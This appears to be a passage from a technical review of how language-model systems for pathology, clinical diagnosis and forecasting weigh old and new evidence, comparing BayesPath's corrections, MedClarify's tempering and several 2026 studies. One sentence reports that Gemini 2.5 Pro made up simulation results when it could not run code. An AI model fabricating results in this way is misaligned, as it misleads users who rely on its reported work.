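An image model first scores the whole slide at low magnification, which gives a starting probability for each diagnosis. BayesPath then looks at a thumbnail and up to 25 regions. For each view, one model writes a description and another scores how well the description supports each diagnosis. BayesPath updates its probabilities after every view. While the probabilities are spread across many diagnoses, it mostly picks new regions at random. As they concentrate on fewer diagnoses, it shifts to mostly picking regions that should separate the leading candidates. It stops when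 one diagnosis reaches a probability of 95%.

Views of one slide show the same tissue, and the same model describes them all, so its mistakes recur. On a set of 30 cancer types, the model favoured lung adenocarcinoma in 44% of views, although only 5% of the slides had it. It gave the same wrong answer for at least three views in 90% of those slides.

The first correction removes built-in answer preferences. BayesPath divides each diagnosis's score by the average score that diagnosis receives on other slides:

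λ(d) = score(d) / average score(d)

Suppose the average scores are 0.40 for lung cancer and 0.05 for ovarian cancer, and the description of a new view scores 0.40 and 0.10. Dividing the new scores by the averages gives 1 and 2, so the description counts as evidence for ovarian cancer even though lung cancer has the higher score. Computing the averages requires no labels, only other slides with the same list of possible diagnoses. When each question has its own answer options, BayesPath has no such slides and skips this step.

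The second correction limits what repeated views can add. With N = 26 views in the budget, the combined evidence for a diagnosis after t views is

L(d) = 1 + (1/N) × Σₛ (λₛ(d) − 1), summed over the t views so far

The bounded formula averages the ratios, counting each unread view as a neutral 1. Wong, Xu and colleagues derive it by assuming that exactly one of the 26 views carries the slide's evidence and that each view is equally likely to be that one. If ten views all have a ratio of 3 for lung cancer, ordinary multiplication gives 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while the bounded formula gives 1 + 10 × 2/26 = 1.77. If all 26 views have a ratio of 3, the bounded formula gives 3, the same as one view counted at full strength.

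For the classification tasks, a third correction uses the describing model's typical mistakes. BayesPath reduces each view to a vote for one diagnosis and estimates, without labels, how often slides of each type produce each vote. It guesses each slide's diagnosis from its votes and starting probabilities, re-estimates the pattern of mistakes from those guesses, and repeats. On the cancer slides, views of ovarian tumours produce a "lung" vote 41% of the time and views of uterine tumours 14%, so a "lung" vote favours ovarian over uterine cancer by a factor of 2.9.

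The tempered update then raises each vote's likelihood to the power of 1/26. One "lung" vote multiplies the odds of ovarian versus uterine cancer by 1.04, and 26 of them multiply it by 2.9.

### What each correction added

BayesPath averaged 58.6% over five tasks, compared with 34.1% for the best competing system that needed no training. The ablations are more useful because they apply different rules to the same descriptions. The first three columns give balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) and the last two give ordinary accuracy, all in percent.

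| How the views are combined | 30 cancer types | 20 organs | Prostate grades | Pathologists' questions | SlideBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 24.8 | 55.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| Language model, 27 billion parameters | 36.8 | 68.0 | 22.1 | 48.7 | 55.8 |
| Multiplying raw scores | 20.9 | 54.6 | 21.8 | – | – |
| + correction for answer preferences | 36.0 | 65.9 | 21.9 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
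| + bounded evidence | 73.0 | 79.8 | 26.2 | 47.7 | 58.4 |
| + typical mistakes (full BayesPath) | 75.3 | 83.4 | 28.2 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

Bounding the evidence made by far the largest difference on the cancer slides, 37 points. It also lowered the ECE, which ranged across the five tasks from 0.33 to 0.67 for multiplication with only the preference correction and from 0.07 to 0.13 for full BayesPath. In another test, Wong, Xu and colleagues copied one description 16 times. The copies changed 59% of the cancer diagnoses under multiplication, 16% when the smaller language model combined the views, and 9% under BayesPath. It hardly helped to warn the language models that the descriptions repeat mistakes. The larger model's average rose from 46.3% to 48.2%, and the smaller one's fell slightly.

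Much of the 37-point gain may come from preserving the starting probabilities. The views together count as about one observation, so even a long run of misreadings does not override a good first scan. On the two sets of questions, which start from equal probabilities rather than a scan, the bound added only 3.4 and 3.7 points. This comparison is rough because those tasks also have fewer options. The accuracy of the scan alone would show how much of the gain comes from preserving the starting probabilities, but none of the ablations includes it.

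The method also looks better by balanced accuracy than by ordinary accuracy. Dividing by average scores removes information about how common each diagnosis is, which helps with rare diagnoses and can hurt with common ones. On the cancer slides, BayesPath leads the smaller language model by 50 points in balanced accuracy and by 36 in ordinary accuracy, which is still a very large lead on the same evidence.

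An exponent of 1/26 is appropriate when the 26 votes are near-copies of each other. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about three independent votes under the formula for correlated findings, and BayesPath, which counts them as one, would be too cautious. In a consultation the exponent would often be far too small, because a fever, a recent flight and a blood test give a doctor different information, and counting ten such answers as one would discard most of it.

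### Tempering the evidence or the whole list

BayesPath shrinks the new evidence and leaves the starting probabilities alone. MedClarify shrinks everything, including the prior and all earlier answers. Log-odds make the difference easy to see. Let xₜ be the log-odds of one disease against another after turn t, and ℓₜ the log likelihood ratio of the new answer. Tempering only the evidence, with an exponent α, gives

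xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αℓₜ

Every answer keeps the weight α for good, and the prior keeps its full weight. Tempering the whole list gives

xₜ = (xₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) / T

Substituting the same formula for xₜ₋₁, then for xₜ₋₂ and so on, divides each older term by T once more:

xₙ = ℓₙ/T + ℓₙ₋₁/T² + … + ℓ₁/Tⁿ + x₀/Tⁿ

An answer from s updates ago therefore has weight T^−(s+1). For the first of ten answers, s is 9, which gives MedClarify's weight of 0.39. The original prior, x₀, shrinks by the same factor. The next table compares this weighting with an α chosen to give ten equal answers the same total weight.

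| Weight after ten turns | Evidence only, α = 0.61 | Whole list, T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 1 | 0.39 |
| First answer | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Last answer | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Ten equal answers together | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Losing the prior matters if the prior comes from how often each disease occurred in past patients. When one disease is 200 times as common as another, ten uninformative answers should leave that ratio at 200. With T = 1.1, it falls to about 8.

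If every answer brings the same evidence ℓ, the log-odds stop rising once the scaling removes as much as the answer adds. Setting x = (x + ℓ)/T gives

x = ℓ / (T − 1)

which is 10ℓ for T = 1.1. This ceiling equals ten unscaled answers, so MedClarify can never reach it in ten turns. A temperature of 2 would lower it to ℓ, so that a repeated finding never counts more than once, but the first of ten answers would then end with a weight of 1/1,024.

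Tempering only the evidence sets no such ceiling unless the exponent depends on the number of observations, as it does in BayesPath. Unlike scaling a finished list, it can also change which diagnosis ranks first, because it changes the weight of the evidence relative to the prior.

Neither kind of tempering can make up for poor likelihoods. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested an explicit Bayesian update on 80 forecasting questions. A language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't, and the ratio of the two ratings served as the likelihood ratio. Murphy kept the running probability out of these prompts so that it couldn't influence the ratings.

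The best α ranged from 0, which means ignoring the evidence, to 0.35, depending on what else the prompt included. The best version scored 65.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 63.1 for the prior alone and 70.4 when the model wrote its own updated probability. Murphy chose α on the same questions used for the scores, so even 65.7 is probably too high. In BayesPath the explicit update beat the language model by a wide margin, but that update could use other slides to correct for the models' tendencies, and Murphy's ratings had no such correction.

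### When forgetting helps

Statisticians who forecast changing series deliberately flatten old probabilities because the best model may change. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) raises the weights of competing models to the power 0.99 before each update, and *Dynamic dependence networks* (2016) uses the same method to give past data less influence. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (2012) explains that old data become less useful when conditions drift, and that an exponent of 1 restores ordinary Bayesian updating.

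MedClarify discounts old evidence much faster than the forecasting method does. Its temperature of 1.1 halves the weight of old evidence in about seven updates, while the forecasting method's power of 0.99 takes about 69. The forecasting method also leaves the newest evidence at full strength, because it flattens the old weights before the update rather than after it.

A patient's disease rarely changes during a ten-question consultation, but forgetting earlier evidence can still help if a finding is out of date, such as a temperature taken yesterday, or if later answers repeat earlier ones. It does harm when an early finding is decisive. Suppose DVT and cellulitis start out equally likely, and the first result is an ultrasound scan that favours DVT by 50 to 1. The scan raises the probability of DVT to 98%, and nine neutral answers should leave it there. With T = 1.1, the odds shrink to 4.5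 to 1 by the end, and the probability falls to 82%. If the scan had come last, the probability would have been 97%.

That calculation assumes that each likelihood describes only the new answer. If the system instead multiplies scores for the whole case, every new list reflects the scan, and the scan's total weight after ten turns is the sum of all ten weights, 6.1. MedClarify's likely arithmetic would then overcount the scan rather than underweight it. The opening complaint also gets a weight of 6.1, which is less than the ten it would get without tempering but far more than the correct weight of one. At T = 2, the complaint would count almost exactly once, but the newest answer would get only half its weight.

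### Fitting a temperature for each turn

A developer could estimate how much to discount from recorded consultations with known diagnoses. The program would compute the lists after turn 1 and choose the T₁ that gives the lowest log loss. It would then keep T₁ fixed, choose T₂ the same way from the lists after turn 2, and so on for each later turn. The recorded consultations should all run to ten turns, because if some stop early, only the hard cases remain for fitting the later temperatures.

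Fitting two numbers per turn would be more informative:

xₜ = aₜxₜ₋₁ + bₜℓₜ

MedClarify's rule sets both a and b to 0.91, and tempering only the evidence sets a to 1. A fitted a below 1 would be evidence that forgetting helps, and a fitted b below 1 would suggest that the new evidence overlaps with the old or is overconfident. Fitting a and b separately for each of ten turns would mean estimating 20 numbers, which is a lot for a few hundred cases, so neighbouring turns could share values. Fitting them may be worth the effort. In forecasting, *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (2022) reports that estimating the forgetting factor was key to the performance of dynamic model averaging. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest tuning the exponents on held-out tasks, but don't test this.

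The closest experiment is in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures ECE at each turn. The models answered general-knowledge questions and then received messages meant to talk them out of their answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one set of questions, ECE rose from 6.4% on the first turn to 26.4% on the second.

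Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict confidence from the model's internal state. When they trained it on all turns pooled together, ECE was 6.6% on the first turn and 21.3% on the second. Training it to match the accuracy at each turn lowered these to 5.0% and 2.3%. This is good evidence for calibrating turn by turn, but the study used persuasive messages rather than medical evidence, and adjusted confidence with a trained network rather than a temperature. None of these studies fits a separate temperature to each turn of a diagnostic consultation.

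## Whether a model's earlier judgment is a sound prior

Carrying an earlier judgment forward helps only if that judgment is sound, however well the system weights old evidence against new. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports a large test on hospital records in which language models estimated intensive-care patients' risk several times during their first day, with and without the model's previous assessment in the prompt. When the previous assessment changed the accuracy of the main model's new estimate, it made the estimate worse about 60% of the time.

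### Risk estimates in intensive care

The records came from MIMIC-IV, an anonymised American hospital database. Zeng and Zhang selected 1,000 patients who went on an invasive ventilator 12 to 72 hours after entering intensive care. They matched each one to a patient of the same sex and similar age, in the same type of unit, who was not invasively ventilated. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the model estimated the probability that the patient would need invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours. Estimates stopped once ventilation began.

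The prompt summarised the patient's measurements from the past 24 hours. In one of the two conditions, it also included the model's assessment from the previous time point, with the estimated risk and the evidence the model had listed for and against deterioration. The main model was Qwen3-8B with visible reasoning switched off. The error of an estimate is its distance from the outcome, so an estimated risk of 70% for a patient who stays off the ventilator has an error of 70 percentage points.

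Zeng and Zhang repeated the test on a second matched set of 2,000 patients, this time predicting the start of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The table shows how adding the previous assessment changed the estimates.

| Effect of the previous assessment | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rose | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Error fell | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Error stayed the same | 23.5% | 24.5% |
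| Average change in error | +3.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Average change in estimated risk | +9.5 points | +10.0 points |

On the ventilation task, average error also rose for the seven other models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Across all eight models, 53% to 60% of the estimates whose error changed got worse. The larger model did better than the smaller one in the Qwen and Mistral families, but slightly worse in MedGemma, a family trained for medicine.

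The rise in estimated risk could explain much of the increase in error. Raising an estimate increases the error for every patient who stays off the ventilator and reduces it for every patient who needs one. If 31% of the outcomes were positive, raising everyone's risk by 9.5 points would increase the average error by 0.69 × 9.5 − 0.31 × 9.5 = 3.6 points, the same as the observed change. A share near 31% is plausible, because half the patients were controls and some of the others needed ventilation more than a day later. These averages therefore can't show whether old mistakes persisted or the model generally estimates higher risks when the prompt includes an earlier assessment.

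The estimates were also poor without the previous assessment. Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.545 and a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every patient a 50% risk. So the study is good evidence against carrying forward a weak predictor's judgments, but it is less informative about a strong predictor.

### Changing only the earlier estimate

To isolate the influence of the earlier number, Zeng and Zhang kept the current measurements fixed, left the rest of the previous assessment blank and set its risk to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the supplied risk from 10% to 90% increased the new ventilation estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, and the vasopressor estimate by 24.5. For ventilation, the average error was 33 points when the extreme value (10% or 90%) was in the direction of the actual outcome and 59 points when it was in the opposite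 direction.

Whether a 26-point shift is too large depends on what information the earlier estimate adds. Under Bayes' rule, moving a prior from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. If the current measurements were equally likely under either outcome, the posterior would move by 80 points. A 26-point shift would then be too small for a prior based on separate information.

But in this study the earlier estimates added almost no new information. All four time points fell within the first 24 hours, and each prompt summarised the previous 24 hours, so it already covered the measurements behind any earlier estimate, apart from some detail about their timing. The correct shift was therefore close to zero. MedClarify's use of earlier rankings has the same problem if the model's new scores already reflect the whole case.

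A single mistake might still fade quickly in this kind of prompt. The new estimate moved about a third as much as the supplied one (26.2 / 80). If each later estimate kept a third of the previous error, a mistake of 80 points would shrink to 26, then 9, then 3. This projection is rough, partly because a real earlier assessment also contains a written argument, which could influence the model more than a bare number.

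### Worsening and improving patients

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the earlier assessment fixed and changing the newest respiratory measurements. In the strongest version, they changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the flow of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. The table gives the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

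| Strength of the change | Patient worsens | Patient improves | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | +0.06 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | +0.16 |

A risk of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. They then subtracted the result for improvement from the result for worsening. When the evidence was moderate or strong, the model still responded more to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement. A system with this bias would be slow to lower a high estimate as a patient recovered.

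Some of the difference may come from the study's design, since equal changes in a measurement may not be equally strong evidence. An oxygen saturation of 96% can fall by seven points but rise by only four, and Zeng and Zhang kept the altered values within physiological limits. Calculating the correct size of the revision would require the likelihood of each measurement.

The model did well when the new evidence only repeated the old measurements. Its estimate changed by 0.7 points on average, and in 97% of cases it didn't change at all.

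### Warnings and a filter

Telling the model to be careful with its earlier assessment didn't solve the problem. Instructing it to judge the current measurements before reading the assessment reduced the pull towards the old estimate by 1.4 points but had no clear effect on accuracy. Warning it that the assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident reduced the pull by 1.3 points but raised the average error by 0.4 points. Weakening the influence of every earlier judgment also weakens the influence of the useful ones.

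Zeng and Zhang then tried a filter outside the model. They scored each of seven respiratory measurements +1 for a clear deterioration since the last time point, −1 for a clear improvement and 0 otherwise. The filter kept the estimate that used the earlier assessment only if the total score reached a set threshold in the same direction as the revision. Otherwise, it used the estimate based on current measurements alone. For example, if the earlier assessment raised a patient's estimated risk from 40% to 55% and the threshold was two, the filter would keep the 55% only if the scores totaled +2 or more.

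With that threshold, the harmful share of accuracy-changing revisions fell from 60.4% to 46.9%, but the filter kept only 5.6% of the estimates that used the earlier assessment. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left the harmful share at about 60%, so the votes identified better revisions. A threshold of three lowered the share to 41.6% but kept only 1.7% of the estimates, too few to show a clear improvement over a threshold of two.

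Even with a threshold of two, the average error was 0.05 points higher than without earlier assessments. For these patients, leaving earlier assessments out of the prompt was simpler and about as accurate.

### BayesBench: overreacting to evidence

A model can also give new evidence too much weight. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on conversations in which evidence arrives over several turns. At intervals, they recorded the probability the model gave each lettered answer to a multiple-choice question, rotating the options to cancel any preference for a letter.

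Two of the tasks have exact Bayesian answers. In one, the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next. Starting from equal belief in every possible bias, the correct probability of heads is

(number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2)

so 25 heads in 100 flips give 26/102, or 25%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

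This overreaction may come partly from how the question is asked. The prompt has the model predict the next flip with a single letter, and the best single guess for this coin is always tails. Post-training that rewards the best answer would push the probability of tails towards 100%, even if the model had estimated the share of heads correctly. The model could therefore be updating correctly while its output probabilities are overconfident, and temperature scaling can reduce that error.

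In the other task with an exact answer, the model reads 50 film ratings by one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's answers were from the Bayesian distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
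| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models identified the user's type better but gave worse probabilities for the rating. Part of the gap between the models' probabilities and the Bayesian calculation is unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the calculation used the full distribution of ratings. The conversation also included the model's earlier guesses about the user's type. The main results don't include a test without those guesses, so their influence is unknown.

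The medical task uses 100 cases, split equally between four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. A simulated patient reveals the symptoms over five to eight messages and may exaggerate them, play them down or insist on a mistaken self-diagnosis. Midway through the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's actual reporting style, but they didn't reliably use that estimate to judge urgency.

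When the patient described the symptoms accurately, models recognised emergencies well but misjudged the middle levels of urgency. Depending on the model, they classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Smaller models tended to overestimate the urgency of observation cases, while larger models tended to underestimate it. Samanta and colleagues see the same overreaction here as in the coin task, but the triage cases have no exact Bayesian answer, so these errors don't show that any particular update was too large.

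The number of turns can also affect the result. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error on the coin task was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten flips per message and 18 with all the flips in one message. The evidence was the same in all three cases, so an exact Bayesian calculation would have given the same answer each time.

### AutoDiscovery: a prior that disappeared

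In another experiment, a model's prior had almost no effect once the model read new evidence. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that searches for surprising scientific findings by comparing a model's belief in a hypothesis before and after a test. In a February 2026 update to the paper, they checked whether GPT-4o could combine the two beliefs by itself. Its initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96, but fell to 0.51 after it read 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it.

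AutoDiscovery combines the beliefs outside the model instead. In the original version, it collects n true-or-false answers before the evidence and n after it, then pools the counts:

belief = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / (2 + 2n)

The result was 0.74. With equal numbers of answers before and after, the formula gives the prior about half the weight, so the result is close to the plain average of 0.96 and 0.51, which is 0.735. The system also has a setting for the weight of the evidence, and doubling that weight would lower the result to about 0.67 if n is 30, the paper's usual number for GPT-4o.

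So 0.74 isn't necessarily the right answer. If the 50 facts cancel out, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues treat the model's answers as independent observations, although 30 answers from one model mostly repeat the same judgment. The test also covers only one hypothesis and one older model, so it is a useful example of a lost prior but weak evidence of how often this happens.

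### In the prompt or in a formula

The intensive-care and AutoDiscovery results are compatible because the earlier judgment took a different form in each. Zeng and Zhang wrote it into the prompt as a number, and the new estimate moved towards it. AutoDiscovery's published prompt for measuring belief contains an instruction to judge the hypothesis from the available evidence, but no earlier probability. GPT-4o's initial belief was therefore only a tendency to answer "true", which the 50 facts in the prompt could easily outweigh.

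An earlier judgment in the prompt can also help. Murphy compared two versions of a forecasting program that kept its full search history. In one version, the model also wrote a probability and a summary of the evidence after each search. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this addition raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which could be chance. Murphy didn't test the probability and the summary separately, so the summary may have produced the gains. These models were also much stronger than Qwen3-8B, and their earlier judgments were probably more worth keeping.

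Newer models can do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves when they reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein and put the prior and the exact behaviour of every measurement in the prompt. All five models they tested soon departed from Bayes' rule without reasoning, but the three that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they used it. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but wrote a working simulation when it could.

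This limits how far the other experiments apply to current systems, since Zeng and Zhang switched off visible reasoning in their main model and Samanta and colleagues read answers produced without it. But the protein task supplies the prior and the likelihoods, which are not given for a real patient. On MedEVM's case reports, which also lack these numbers, reasoning mode made models commit to a diagnosis earlier and made most of them less accurate.

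Keeping the probabilities outside the model still helps when a system makes a new call at every turn. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, which must be consistent with one another. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 10%. They recommend storing an explicit record of beliefs even if the model does the updating.

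A formula applies the prior and the evidence with known weights, and a developer can inspect both, but the formula provides no check on whether either number is right. Murphy's explicit Bayesian updates, for example, did worse than the model's own forecasts because the likelihoods were poor.

### A wrong favourite over six answers

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf has cellulitis, but the opening list gives DVT 0.97 and cellulitis 0.03. She then gives six answers. Each adds new information and is twice as likely with cellulitis as with DVT, so the odds of DVT start at 32 to 1 and halve with every answer. The table shows the probability of DVT under four versions of the update.

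| Answers so far | Start at 0.97 | Start at 0.97, T = 1.1 each turn | Start at 0.70 | Start at 0.97, likelihoods too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

In the first version, every step follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet DVT still has a probability of 80% after three answers against it and is as likely as cellulitis after five. Scaling with T = 1.1 at each turn makes cellulitis more likely one answer sooner. Starting DVT at 0.70 makes cellulitis more likely after two answers.

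The last column assumes that the model estimates each answer as only 1.2 times as likely with cellulitis as with DVT, when the true figure is 2. DVT stays above 90% throughout, and it would take 20 such answers to put cellulitis ahead. Someone looking only at the list would see that the entropy barely changes and might blame the patient's answers.

A stopping rule could make the mistake permanent. The opening lead of 0.94 exceeds MedClarify's threshold of 0.85, so a system that applied that threshold to the opening list would stop before receiving any of the six answers. Scaling the opening list once, with a T fitted to past cases, could lower the top probability from 0.97 to 0.70, as in the third version. The consultation would then continue, and cellulitis would take the lead after two answers. Correcting the weak likelihoods requires different data, namely how often patients with each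 disease give each answer.
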